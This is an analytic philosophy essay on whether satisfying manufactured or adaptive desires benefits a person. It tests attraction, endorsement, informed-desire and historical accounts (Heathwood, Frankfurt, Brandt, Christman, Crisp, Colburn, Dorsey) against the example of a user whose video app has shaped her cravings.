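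If it is good to acquire desires that are satisfied, we might as well acquire as many as possible. The paper *The Desire Machine* describes an imaginary device that operates on you so that you want everything that actually happens. You then return to the real world with no unmet wants, enjoy whatever comes, and never try to change anything. Unlike Nozick's experience machine, which gives a person experiences that suit her desires, this one changes her desires to suit the world. Most people would think the operation bad for them. But the simplest desire theory implies that it is very good for them, and so does hedonism, since life afterwards is so pleasant.

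The paper argues that an ordinary way of thinking about changes of desire leads to the machine. If we judge a change by the desires a person already has, almost any change is a mistake, and we should never have given up our childhood wish to be astronauts. So it seems better to judge the change by the desires she would have afterwards. But then she should prefer desires that are easy to satisfy, such as to take up woodworking rather than to visit Mars, and the easiest to satisfy are desires for things that have already happened.

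Some desire theorists reply that a change is reasonable only if it makes a person's desires more coherent. As *The Desire Machine* points out, few adults want a more coherent version of what they wanted at five, and somebody who wants nothing is perfectly coherent. Even if the coherence requirement gives us reason not to enter the machine, it doesn't show that life afterwards is worse.

The paper's own solution is to weight each satisfied desire by how well it fits its object, meaning how desirable the object really is. If Ana's original wants have a weight of 1 and her craving for mediocre clips has a weight of 0.2, her total falls from 6 to 4 + (0.2 × 5) = 5. At a weight of 0.4 she would break even. Weighting can support Galbraith's doubts about a contrived want, but the want's origin doesn't affect its weight. A taste for Austen would count in full even if a publisher had created it to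 sell books. This solution requires desire theorists to accept a standard of what is worth wanting that doesn't come from anyone's actual desires. The standard can still vary between individuals. In the paper's example, dog food is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner.

### Yu's hidden desires

Yu tries to avoid the need for such a standard by looking for desires that the usual descriptions leave out. In an example from Dorsey, Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has one last set of tests to take. She could instead take a pill that replaces this ambition with an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which she already is. She seems to do equally well either way, yet taking the pill looks like a mistake.

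According to Yu, taking the pill looks like a mistake because we assume that Faith has other desires too. She probably wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, for example, and doesn't want a drug to alter her mind. Suppose one such desire has a strength of 3. If she takes the tests, she satisfies both desires and scores 5 + 3 = 8. If she takes the pill, she scores 5 − 3 = 2. The pill might also give her a desire of strength 3 to be rid of her old ambition, but that would only raise her score to 5. That extra desire would need a strength of 6 to produce a tie, and Yu accepts that Faith would then be equally well off either way.

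Ana may have had a hidden desire of this kind. Suppose that when she installed the app, she wanted, with a strength of 3, not to have a company reshape her tastes for its own profit. Her score was then 6 + 3 = 9, and if she still has this desire, it is now 4 + 5 − 3 = 6. The app has therefore lowered her score by 3, though it would have raised it by 3 if she had never had this desire. Most desire theorists hold that such a desire can be frustrated without her knowing, as Parfit does of the desire not to be deceived.

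The answer depends on Ana having this desire and keeping it. A user who never minded what companies did to her tastes would still gain 3, and one who gradually stopped minding would break even at 9. Yu thinks this is correct. If a small child could trade her desire for chocolate ice cream for an equally strong desire for vanilla, and got vanilla, she would lose nothing. The desire machine is a harder case for this method, because the machine could add enough new desires to outweigh any number of hidden ones.

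### Heathwood's defence of artificial desires

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, defends a summing theory that discounts no intrinsic desire. He imagines that late-night infomercials have left him wanting nothing more than a Flowbee Vacuum Haircut System. Many people think satisfying a desire with this history wouldn't benefit him. Heathwood replies that we can object to the process that produced a desire without concluding that the desire is defective.

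He separates what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. If a thirsty man drinks from a polluted river, quenching his thirst is good in itself. If he were going to die a few minutes later whatever he did, drinking would make those minutes better. But if he lives, the illness that follows frustrates so many of his other desires that drinking is bad for him overall.

Satisfying an artificial desire can be bad overall in the same way. A buyer who breaks his budget for the haircut system may have to go without things he wants more. He may also lose interest when the parcel arrives, which Heathwood thinks is typical of desires that marketing creates. On Heathwood's theory, he then gets no benefit, because getting a thing satisfies a desire only if the person still wants it at the time. But if the buyer is glad to have the system and stays glad, Heathwood says it has made him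 better off, and presents this as the anti-paternalist view.

Critics might say that the buyer doesn't really want the gadget, or that the desire is inauthentic. Heathwood can make sense of this only as the claim that the desire conflicts with many of the buyer's other desires. If it does, satisfying it will frustrate those other desires, and the sum already includes that loss.

On this view, the app can harm Ana through her craving only by affecting her other desires. If she still has the displaced wants, she gains 1, as calculated above. If the app had displaced wants with a strength of 3 instead of 2, her total would be 3 + 5 − 3 = 5, and she would lose 1. The rule that a desire must last while the person gets the thing could matter even more for a video feed. If Ana is always drawn to the next clip and loses interest as soon as it starts, she never gets a clip while she wants it, so the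 5 is not counted.

Heathwood's defence is less convincing if the app also weakens the desires it displaces. If Ana stops wanting to see her friends, the app frustrates none of her desires and leaves her 3 better off. Heathwood could reply that her life has become worse in some respect other than wellbeing. He says something similar about a man who wants only to count blades of grass, who may be doing well for himself even though his life lacks excellence. Parfit's drug displaces almost nothing, so Heathwood couldn't explain our reluctance to accept it by frustrated desires alone. He leaves that case aside in the 2005 paper, though he later restricted his theory to desires for things a person finds genuinely attractive.

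## Tests based on what the person now wants, enjoys or endorses

Heathwood counts only desires for things a person finds attractive, regardless of where the desires came from. Two older tests also ignore a desire's origin. One counts a desire if the person wants to have it, and the other counts it if it would survive full knowledge of the facts. To apply any of the three, we need to know only Ana's attitudes, either her present ones or those she would have if she knew more, so we don't have to reconstruct a year of A/B tests. But a company that can change what Ana wants may also be able to change how she feels about wanting it.

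### Whether the thing appeals to her

*Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) distinguishes two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever they are disposed to try to get. In the other sense, they want only what genuinely attracts them, which means they find it appealing, feel at least some enthusiasm for it and tend to view it with pleasure. Heathwood borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling. After a morning's work, a man longs to go for a walk, but a depressed acquaintance asks for his company, and he visits with a sinking heart. He wanted to visit in the behavioural sense, because he chose to, but only the walk appealed to him.

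Heathwood's rule is that a desire counts toward a person's good if and only if its object genuinely appeals to her, and the stronger the appeal, the more she gains by getting it. A record of Ana's choices can't show whether anything she chose appealed to her, so the rule separates wellbeing from revealed preference. Heathwood accepts that attraction is harder to measure than choice, but he doesn't think that making wellbeing easy to measure makes a theory of it more likely to be true.

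The rule easily excludes Warren Quinn's case of a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he finds switched off. Turning on radios doesn't appeal to him, so it does him no good. Heathwood thinks Parfit's addict is probably in the same position. If so, Heathwood can now explain why the morning injections don't benefit the addict.

If Ana reaches for her phone without finding the videos appealing, her scrolling is like turning on radios. She does find her perfume appealing each time she wears it, so it benefits her even if adverts produced the appeal. In clear cases like these, the rule excludes compulsive scrolling but still counts a desire that an advert created.

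But Ana's scrolling might not be a clear case, because something about it may attract her. Heathwood describes someone who takes a drug to feel relaxed and feels nothing. He got the drug, but only the feeling attracted him, so he gained nothing. Similarly, if only the prospect of a video she will love attracts Ana, the nine dull swipes out of ten don't count toward her good. Attraction can also spread to things that accompany a reward. A heroin addict may come to find the ritual of preparing the needle appealing in itself, and Heathwood accepts that the ritual then does him a little good. In the same way, if Ana now finds the flick of her thumb soothing, every swipe counts toward her good, including the dull ones.

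A craving of the kind Berridge and Robinson studied is harder to classify. Ana may find a video alluring beforehand but get no pleasure from watching it. Heathwood thinks that anyone who is attracted to something while believing she has it takes pleasure in it. If he is right, Ana's attraction has ended by the time the video plays, so her craving doesn't meet his requirement that a desire last until it is satisfied. He says his main argument doesn't depend on this link between attraction and pleasure, but without the link it isn't clear whether a joyless craving is a kind of attraction.

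A more serious objection is that the rule can favour a craving over the person's own judgment. Heathwood imagines a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes. Smoking appeals to him strongly, and not smoking has no appeal, though he chooses it all day. On Heathwood's theory, he has a bad month for the sake of his later health, which seems right. But suppose that Ana finds the videos delightful and has calmly concluded that she should stop watching them. The rule counts her delight but does not count her conclusion. It would also count her aversion if the thought of another wasted evening repelled her.

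Heathwood accepts this consequence. He says that if Parfit's drug really appealed to the addict, it would benefit the addict even if he wished he weren't addicted. Since the drug does no other harm, supplying it is more like introducing someone to a new food or hobby than making him an addict. This is a reasonable answer for a drug that has no downside for the user. Ana's videos, however, take up three hours a day. Heathwood can count what she misses as a loss, but only if it still appeals to her.

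A momentary attraction can also count for too much. Mariqueo-Russell's *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* argues against the view that a desire's strength when it is satisfied determines the benefit. On that view, someone in a fit of road rage might gain more by shouting at another driver than by finishing a book he has wanted to write for years. Mariqueo-Russell proposes that a desire's average strength and its duration should both affect the benefit. That would reduce the value of giving in to a sudden urge when a notification arrives. But it might increase the value of satisfying Ana's months-long craving, if we treat the craving as one long desire rather than hundreds of short ones. Mariqueo-Russell gives some support to treating it as one, since he thinks a person can have a desire without feeling it at the time, as is usually true of the desire to keep one's job.

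### Whether she wants to have the desire

People have desires about their own desires. Ana might want to stop wanting the videos, and a bored student might want to want to study. Harry Frankfurt calls these second-order desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something or not to do it.

Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their desire for the drug so that he can understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and he might arrange things so that he couldn't. More often, someone who wants a desire also wants it to move her to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. The endorsement test uses second-order volitions, so a desire counts if and only if the person wants it to be the one that moves her.

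Frankfurt used second-order desires to explain free will. According to Heathwood, Peter Railton and other philosophers have since built theories of wellbeing on them. Robert Arrington used endorsement to defend advertising.

Frankfurt describes three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always fails. He wants to be moved by his desire to abstain, so he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug isn't his own. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving began to fade, he would try to restore it. The wanton addict may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he has no view about which of his desires should move him.

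On the endorsement test, satisfying the craving benefits the willing addict but not the unwilling one. The videos do Ana good if she is glad of their pull, but not if she resents it. Her liking for the perfume counts if she is happy to be moved by it. But most people have never asked themselves whether they want to like a perfume. A strict version of the test would exclude all unexamined tastes, along with everything that babies and animals want. A looser version could count any desire that the person doesn't reject. That would include the liking for the perfume, but also the desire to scroll of someone who never thinks about it.

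Parfit objected that if we ignore desires people would rather not have, we have to ignore the desire to escape agony. A test based on Frankfurt's stronger attitude, wanting a desire to move one to act, seems to avoid this problem, but it also counts the injections of Parfit's addict toward his good. A woman in agony may wish she had no desire to escape it, but while the pain lasts, she wants that desire to move her to take a painkiller. Similarly, the addict would rather not crave the drug, but since he does, and going without would soon hurt, he wants the craving to move him to take the injection.

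Another difficulty is that a second-order desire is itself a desire, so we can ask why it should have authority over the others. Suppose Ana wants to want the videos because her friends watch them, but also wishes she cared less about fitting in. She then has a third-order desire that conflicts with her second-order one. If every desire must be backed by a higher-order one before it counts, the series never ends and no desire counts.

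Frankfurt replied that the series stops when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, because she has then decided that no further question about it remains. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes the objection that this merely forbids anyone to go on to higher-order desires. The philosopher Adrian Piper adds that we can't decide whether any questions remain. If a desire is suspect, a person's firm commitment to it doesn't change that.

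A desire theorist could stop the regress at the highest level at which Ana has a view. Few people have third-order desires, so the regress would usually be short. This makes the test usable, but it doesn't explain why the highest attitude a person happens to have should decide what is good for her.

The explanation matters most when someone else has produced that attitude. Imagine a hypnotist who makes someone crave a drug and also makes him glad of the craving. An app company could do the same with gentler methods. Suppose it sends Ana a film about the videos she watched that year, calls her a "night owl" and introduces her to a group who are proud of watching late. She comes to like being a night owl and would be sorry to lose the craving. She now passes the endorsement test because the company has manufactured the endorsement as well as the craving.

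Frankfurt considered a person whom someone else had deliberately made into a willing addict. He thought both might be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people can each be fully responsible for turning on a light if they flick separate switches at the same moment and either would have been enough. This view of responsibility is plausible, but it doesn't show that the drug benefits the addict. Ana's approval is no better evidence of benefit than her craving was, because the company had the same reason to produce both.

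Defenders of the endorsement test can point out that everyone's approvals have outside causes. Ana's parents may have taught her to be glad that she likes reading, and if that disqualified her endorsement, hardly any endorsements would count. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks endorsements must be free of outside influence. But a defender who accepts the parents' influence and rejects the company's has to compare the two processes, because Ana's present attitudes could be the same after either.

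### Whether the desire would survive the facts

According to Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, most defenders of desire theories had come to think that what matters is not what people actually want but what they would want in better conditions. The philosopher Richard Brandt worked out one version in detail in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called his procedure cognitive psychotherapy, although no therapist is needed. It has the following steps, most of which Sennett sets out in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*:

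1. Take one of the person's intrinsic desires.
2. Collect the available information that is relevant to it. For Brandt, this means roughly what current science and public evidence support, and a fact is relevant if thinking about it would alter the desire.
3. Have the person bring this information to mind repeatedly, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time.
4. Keep out all other influences, including anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation.
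5. Call the desire irrational if it would disappear under this treatment, and rational if it would not.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Brandt's theory holds that a person's good is the satisfaction of her rational desires. A desire counts as rational if it would survive Brandt's procedure for testing desires, even if she never goes through it.

Brandt relied on the psychology of conditioning to explain how facts could remove a desire for something wanted for its own sake. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter by Piper, describes the procedure as an attempt to modify idiosyncratic associations from childhood, partly by training people to notice differences. For example, a boy who dislikes all dogs because one bit him may lose the dislike if he repeatedly pictures how different most dogs are from that one. Brandt expected the procedure to remove many desires that a person's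 culture had aroused artificially, so it seems well suited to desires created by advertising.

Whenever Ana feels drawn to the app, she could picture the dull videos she is likely to see, how tired she will be at midnight, and the tests the company used to time its notifications. If her craving then fades, satisfying it does her no good. But it might persist, just as cinema-goers ate stale popcorn out of habit even though they knew they disliked it. A liking that comes from seeing a brand beside a celebrity may be just as hard to change. It never depended on a belief about the product, so there is no false belief to correct.

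Brandt admitted that his procedure may not remove some tastes that people learn firmly at an early age, and he classed those tastes as rational. Sennett objects that this makes rational the desires of a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger, and those of an alcoholic who has lost his family and his job and still can't control his drinking. This is especially awkward for manufactured wants, because a taste is more likely to pass Brandt's test if a company instils it firmly, and the best time to do that is in childhood.

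Sennett reports that Norman Daniels thought Brandt's procedure too weak and suggested more powerful techniques for clearly mistaken desires. Brandt had excluded such techniques because they could covertly introduce somebody's values. This is a good reason to exclude them, since a therapist who rewarded Ana for losing interest in videos would be one more outsider reshaping her tastes. Sennett suggests a third category, non-rational, for desires that the facts would neither weaken nor strengthen. "Non-rational" seems to describe a firmly conditioned taste better than "rational" does, but it leaves open whether satisfying that taste is good for the person.

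Brandt's procedure may also destroy harmless tastes. Bees make honey by repeatedly regurgitating nectar, and a woman who vividly pictured this at every breakfast might stop wanting honey, even though there was nothing wrong with her liking it. The fact about bees counts as relevant by Brandt's definition because thinking about it changed her desire. Similarly, a cola drinker might stop enjoying her favourite brand if she kept thinking about how she failed to recognise it in a blind tasting.

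Brandt could reply that the pleasure of eating honey is also a fact, which the woman must picture just as vividly. The pleasure might then outweigh her disgust, but that would depend on how squeamish she is, which seems to have little to do with whether honey is good for her. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* similarly objects that Brandt confuses conditioning with reasoning and separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational from irrational. Advertisers also use vivid, repeated and well-timed messages. Brandt's procedure allows only facts, but these may still affect her the way an advert does.

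### An adviser who knows everything

Railton's version of the idea avoids part of this problem. Loeb (1995) quotes his view that a person's good is what he "would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Suppose an idealised Ana, Ana-plus, meets these conditions and advises the real one. Ana-plus may have gone off honey herself, but she can still want Ana to have some, since Ana enjoys it. She might also want Ana to be free of the craving even if no amount of information would remove it. However, Ana-plus starts with Ana's character, including any changes the company has made to it. If the company has given Ana a deep love of the videos that would persist once she knew the facts, Ana-plus may recommend more of them.

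Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that such an adviser may be too remote to have any authority over the person she advises. Someone with vivid knowledge of every life Ana could lead might care about different things, and might think Ana's pleasures hardly worth having. One reply is that we are asking what Ana-plus would want if she were going to be in Ana's position, not what she wants for herself. It is also sensible to defer to people who know more, as a thirsty man does when he listens to someone who has tested the river. But the man already wants to avoid illness, so the advice serves his own aim, and it is less clear why Ana should defer to someone whose aims have changed.

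The adviser might also reach no definite verdict. In a 1994 paper, David Sobel pointed out that she would have to know what two lives are like from the inside to compare them fully, and that some lives look different to anyone who remembers the alternatives. Suppose Ana-plus samples a life with the craving and then a life without it. The calm evenings may seem empty to her because she is used to the craving. If she samples the two lives in the reverse order, the craving may seem like a nuisance. This is much like Dixit and Norman's choice between pre-advert and post-advert tastes.

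Railton's supporters could accept a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, and otherwise treat neither life as better. That would settle easy cases, such as an app that makes Ana lose sleep and friends, but not a craving that nobody would choose in advance and that everyone with it is glad to have.

### Four cases

The attraction test, the endorsement test and Brandt's information test disagree about some fairly ordinary wants. In the table, Ana's resented craving is for videos that don't appeal to her, and she wishes it would go away. The enjoyed brand is her perfume, which she likes and is happy to like. The endorsed habit comes from a language app whose streak counter has trained her to practise Italian every morning. The lessons bore her, but she is glad to have the urge. In the last case, the videos again don't appeal to her, but the company has also taught her to approve of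 craving them.

| Want | Attraction | Endorsement | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resented craving | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts if the facts wouldn't remove it |
| Enjoyed brand | Counts | Counts | Counts unless the facts would spoil it |
| Endorsed habit | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts if the facts wouldn't remove it |
| Craving with engineered endorsement | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts if the facts wouldn't remove it |

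The attraction test seems too strict about the Italian lessons, though Ana's progress towards speaking Italian can still count if the thought of speaking it excites her. The test excludes the craving in the last row only because the company changed Ana's opinion of the videos without making them appealing to her. If the company had also made her delight in the videos, and her delight had survived learning the facts, the craving would pass all three tests. Heathwood would treat the videos as a new hobby. Anyone who still thought the videos did her no good would have to object to how the company produced the taste, or to the videos themselves.

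## Tests based on how the desire was formed

Ana's desire could pass the attraction, endorsement and information tests and still seem worthless because of how the company produced it. On a historical view, how a desire came about can disqualify it, whatever the person now thinks of it. Colburn's *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015) gives an extreme example: if a hypnotist makes you want to behave like a chicken, clucking doesn't seem to do you any good. It is harder to explain why hypnosis disqualifies a desire without also disqualifying the desires people learn from parents, teachers and friends.

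### Sumner and Christman

L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) gives one reason to look at a person's past. Sumner identifies wellbeing with happiness, by which he means a person's satisfaction with her life, both in how it feels and in how she judges it. But he counts this satisfaction as wellbeing only if it is informed and autonomous, because otherwise it may not reflect her own point of view.

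Sumner explains the first requirement with a woman who has been happy for years, relying on her partner's devotion, and then learns that her partner was unfaithful. Sumner thinks that whether those years were good for her depends on how she judges them once she knows, so a missing fact matters only if it would change her mind about her life. She may decide that the happiness was hollow, or she may regret nothing.

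The second requirement covers people who would stay content even if they knew the facts, because indoctrination or a narrow upbringing taught them to expect little. Sumner accepts what people say about their lives unless there is reason to think such conditioning explains it. He would accept Ana's account of her life until someone showed what the company had done to her. Even then, the company may have changed only her taste in videos, not the standards by which she judges her life.

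John Christman proposed a more exact test in 1991. His subject was autonomy rather than wellbeing, but a desire theorist could adopt the test by counting only autonomous desires. Aylsworth (2020), in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, quotes Christman's three conditions for an autonomous desire, which are roughly these:

1. The person attended to the way the desire was developing and did not resist it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
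2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

If Ana could have watched the product team at work during her first year, she would have seen it send notifications when she was likely to be bored, because a trial had shown that this increases viewing. If she would then have switched the notifications off, the desire they helped to produce is not autonomous under Christman's test, even if she is now glad to have it. Unlike the endorsement test, which is about the desire itself, Christman's is about the process behind it.

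The result may depend on how much of the process Ana sees at once. If the company made forty changes, each adding 1% to her viewing, she might not have minded any single change but still have objected to a plan to increase her viewing by half. Christman's conditions don't determine which reaction matters. The company might also have taught her early on not to mind such methods. She could then reflect clearly and without self-deception, and still accept everything that followed.

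### The dispute over advertising

In 1982 Robert Arrington defended advertising with a test that doesn't depend on how a desire was formed. According to course notes on his article, “Advertising and Behavior Control”, he first rejected the idea that only innate desires are really ours, because culture gives us our desires for art, music and knowledge, as Hayek had also pointed out. He suggested instead that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it. If a woman sees an advert for face cream, wants the cream and doesn't reject the want, then the want is hers, even though the advert induced it.

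Arrington thought most of the desires he got from advertising were like this. His evidence, which Aylsworth quotes, was that he often bought the same product again "without regret or remorse". The lack of regret is better evidence than the repeat purchases, since people also buy things again out of habit.

Roger Crisp replied in 1987. He accepted that an autonomous desire must fit the person's second-order desires, but thought Arrington had overlooked one of them. His main argument goes like this:

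1. A desire is autonomous only if it is consistent with the person's second-order desires.
2. Many people have a strong second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason.
3. Persuasive adverts manipulate people in this way, by linking products to desires they don't know they have.
4. So the desires these adverts produce conflict with at least one second-order desire.
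5. So they are not autonomous, even if the buyer is glad to have them.

Crisp's example is a cosmetic called Pongo Peach. The buyer says she wants to look good, but she buys it because adverts have linked it to her unconscious desire for adventure. Crisp adds that the buyer can't choose freely, because she can't weigh up a reason she doesn't know she has. Arrington had defined control so narrowly that a controller must bring about every condition needed for the act. Advertisers don't control buyers under this definition, because they don't create conditions such as thirst. Crisp answered with the example of an evil genius who forces someone to dance a jig by exploiting a desire the victim already had, which is surely control even though the genius didn't create the desire.

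Crisp's argument has a gap between lines 4 and 5 when read as an argument about wellbeing. Ana can love her perfume, be glad that she loves it, and resent how the makers brought this about. She resents them for ignoring a meta-preference, which is a preference about how her preferences are formed. That unsatisfied preference is a reason to subtract something from her total, as Yu does with hidden desires, but it doesn't show that the perfume is worth nothing to her. Line 3 also overstates how much adverts rely on secrecy. The best-known story of hidden influence, in which a New Jersey cinema sold more popcorn by flashing messages too briefly for anyone to notice, was apparently a hoax.

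Aylsworth thinks Crisp's argument condemns too much. In his example, Samantha has tried everything to stop smoking and finally goes to a hypnotist, who succeeds by exploiting one of her unconscious fears. Crisp's view implies that this undermines her autonomy. That implication seems wrong, since she asked for help and might gladly accept how it worked. So bypassing someone's reason can't be enough to make a desire alien to them. Aylsworth concludes that what matters is whether the person accepts, or would accept, the process, and he adopts Christman's test.

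He then compares two users of social media. Maya's sites stoke her unconscious fears to keep her reading, and she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo tells his favourite site that he wants to read a wide range of views, but sticks to a few partisan outlets. The site uses his unconscious desire for sex appeal by showing him adverts that subtly suggest well-read people have more of it, and he starts to read more widely. Maya would reject her treatment if she understood it, but Ricardo might not, because his served an aim he had given the site. Aylsworth admits that Ricardo could object too, and claims only that some people could accept such treatment.

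Most manipulative advertising is still wrong on Aylsworth's view, because he thinks few people would accept a company planting desires in them merely for profit. He would accept reminders about his streak from an app that helped him study German, since he has chosen that aim himself. But he adds that someone who accepts reminders to exercise should ask why she wants to exercise. If the reason is an unrealistic body image that others forced on her, the desire to exercise may not be her own either. It is hard to know how far back this questioning should go.

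### Sour grapes and covert influence

People's circumstances can also change what they want, without any advertiser. In the fable, a fox decides that some grapes are sour and stops wanting them because he can't reach them. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made this the standard example of an adaptive preference. Elster asked why we should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if their limited options have already shaped those wants.

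Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes severely malnourished women in an Indian village without a reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. If we judged their lives only by whether they got what they wanted, we would have found little wrong. Nussbaum concluded that we need a standard that doesn't depend on what people have come to want, and proposed a list of things everyone should be able to do and be.

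Adaptive preferences usually lead people to settle for less, whereas companies try to make people want more. In both cases, though, something other than a thing's merits explains why the person wants it.

Adapting can also be sensible. A woman who can't become a pianist might deliberately take up singing and come to love it. Elster called this character planning and approved of it, but Colburn thinks, in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), that Elster never explained how it differs from what the fox does. The difference can't just be that the fox changes his preferences unconsciously, because people also become hungry or sleepy without deciding to.

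Colburn proposes that the fox is under covert influence. An influence is covert if it can explain a person's preference only while it is hidden from her. The fox can't think "I believe the grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on believing it for that reason. Similarly, Crisp thought Pongo Peach would look ridiculous if its adverts openly told people with a sense of adventure to buy it. By contrast, the woman who takes up singing knows exactly what she is doing and why.

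In his 2015 chapter, Colburn applies this to wellbeing. He calls a preference authentic if satisfying it contributes to a person's life going well, and argues that the authentic preferences are the ones without covert explanations. He rejects the simpler rule that other people must not have caused the preference. Someone who lends you a Handel CD, hoping to get you hooked, doesn't make your love of Handel inauthentic, and an addiction isn't authentic just because nobody else caused it.

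Colburn's rule gives a clear reason to discount some desires, but it may not cover much of what app designers do, because an influence isn't covert if it still explains someone's behaviour after she knows about it. A gambler can know how a slot machine pays out and still want to play. Ana could read about unpredictable rewards and carry on swiping because of them, and a streak counter works even though users can see it. Colburn could answer as he does about subliminal adverts for ice cream. He says that once people learn what happened, they either find other reasons for wanting the ice cream or reject the desire, and the explanation changes either way. But Ana might neither find other reasons for swiping nor reject her desire to do it.

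In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) argues that Colburn hasn't shown anything to be wrong with preferences that covert influences produce. He has also defended many adaptive preferences as fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes these from irrational ones by the person's own appraisal of her preference. He concedes that it is unclear how much reflection this requires, since people can endorse foolish preferences and nobody can consider every relevant fact. This is close to the endorsement test and has the same problem, which is that the person's approval may itself be engineered.

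### Whether the process ever explains the problem

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic. He argues that if they are, it can't be because they are adaptive. One can argue for this conclusion as follows:

1. Some adaptive preferences are harmless, such as that of a short man who comes to want the height he has.
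2. So when an adaptive preference is a problem, something else about it must make the difference. Perhaps the person lacks information, or the thing she prefers is bad for her.
3. That other feature would be just as much of a problem in a preference that hadn't adapted to anything.
4. So the other feature explains the problem, and adaptation does not.

The argument works well for Nussbaum's villagers. They didn't know they were malnourished, and malnutrition is bad for people. A rich man who knew as little about his diet would have the same problem, even though he could eat whatever he liked.

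Line 3 is the weakest step, because two features might matter only in combination, as a lit match and a room full of gas cause an explosion only together. Colburn describes a woman who responds to sexism at work by giving up her ambition to run the company and sincerely preferring a lesser job. She may have no false beliefs, and the lesser job may be pleasant. If we still think she has lost something, perhaps it matters that her preference adapted to an injustice. A follower of Dorsey can reply that the injustice was bad for her because it denied her a job she wanted and would have done well, and that it would have been equally bad if she had gone on wanting the job.

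A version of this argument applies to manufactured wants. The taste for Jane Austen shows that a want isn't disqualified just because someone deliberately encouraged it for profit. If satisfying Ana's craving does her no good, this may be because the videos bore her or have replaced her friends. Either explanation would be just as good if she had picked up the craving by chance.

Eftekhari (2021), in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, argues that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive error, in which people change the meaning of the reasons that support the new preference. For example, a man who wanted a promotion for the "responsibility" might fail to get it and then decide that ordering the stationery is a real responsibility. If Eftekhari is right, the process that forms a preference can itself be at fault. A manufactured want could involve a similar error if a campaign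 led Ana to think that "time for myself" meant time on the app. But an advert that pairs crisps with a footballer need not change the meaning of anyone's reasons, so it may involve no such error. The man in the example could also still be happy in his job, despite having reasoned badly about it.

### Four hard cases

Everyone's first desires come from processes they couldn't have judged. Parents take a child to concerts, praise her for sharing and feed her the food they like. A small child can't reflect on any of this, and Aylsworth accepts that his account doesn't extend to people who are incapable of minimally rational reflection. We could ask the adult whether she would have resisted, but she will answer with values her parents helped to give her, and a cult member's daughter will do the same. Hardly any desires count if we ignore such answers, but trusting them means that a thorough indoctrination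 counts as a good upbringing.

Colburn's test does better here. Parents can tell a child that they took her to concerts so that she would love music, and she will usually still love it. But not every childhood influence is so open. A girl might take up chess because she craves her father's attention, while sincerely believing that she just likes the game. Forty years later, her father is dead and she still plays every week. It would be absurd to say that chess has never done her any good. Colburn could say that her desire now has a different explanation, because the games themselves absorb her. That seems right, but it implies that tastes produced by companies can also outgrow their origins.

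A man might buy a ticket to hear Handel mainly because the concert hall's advert shows glamorous people in evening dress, but soon come to love the music, join a choir and sing for thirty years. He might well have resisted the desire to go if he had seen how the advert worked on him, so Christman's test could disqualify that desire. It would be strange if the test also disqualified his thirty years of singing. Someone applying it could avoid this by treating his later love of the music as a separate desire with a better history. Ana's desire is harder to divide in this way. The company is still adjusting her feed, so the process that created her desire also helps sustain it.

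Mia and Zoe love the same short films equally, watch them for the same hour each evening and are equally content with their lives. A company produced Mia's taste by testing what would keep her watching, using methods she would have rejected. Zoe got hers from a grandfather who loved cinema. If a desire's history is part of what makes satisfying it good for someone, Zoe benefits every evening and Mia doesn't. A power cut would then deprive only Zoe of something good, which is hard to believe when they would be equally disappointed.

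A defender of the historical view might compare Mia with Sumner's deceived woman, who also couldn't feel what was wrong. But that woman lacked the faithful partner she wanted, whereas Mia gets the films she wants. If Mia also wants her tastes to be free of a company's influence, that is one more hidden desire to subtract, but it doesn't justify treating her evenings as worthless.

Some manipulation turns out well. The gym used invented statistics to frighten Ana into running, which became a hobby she loved for thirty years. On a strict reading of Christman's test, her desire to run is not her own, since she would have resisted if she had seen the gym making up the figures. Under Sumner's requirement, which gives a more plausible result, the running would count toward her good if she learned the truth and still thought it had made her life better.

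### Benefit, evidence and blame

A desire's history could matter in three ways. It could partly determine whether satisfying the desire benefits the person, as Colburn holds. It could be evidence about whether satisfying the desire benefits her. Or it could show only that somebody wronged her.

Mia and Zoe are a reason to doubt the first of these. The hypnotised man who wants to cluck is misleading support for it, because most people already think clucking is not worth doing. Suppose the hypnotist had instead given him a lasting love of Handel, without removing anything else he cared about, and he listened every day with great pleasure. The hypnotist may have done something outrageous, but it no longer seems obvious that the music does the man no good. If our judgment changes when only the object of the desire changes, hypnosis was not what made the clucking worthless.

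History is more useful as evidence. If all we know about Mia and Zoe is where their tastes came from, we should have more confidence in Zoe's. Her grandfather probably showed her films he thought she would enjoy, while the company chose whatever kept Mia watching. Once we learn that both women sleep well, see their friends and enjoy the films equally, that difference matters much less. It would matter again if we doubted Mia's account of her enjoyment, because the company may have influenced that too.

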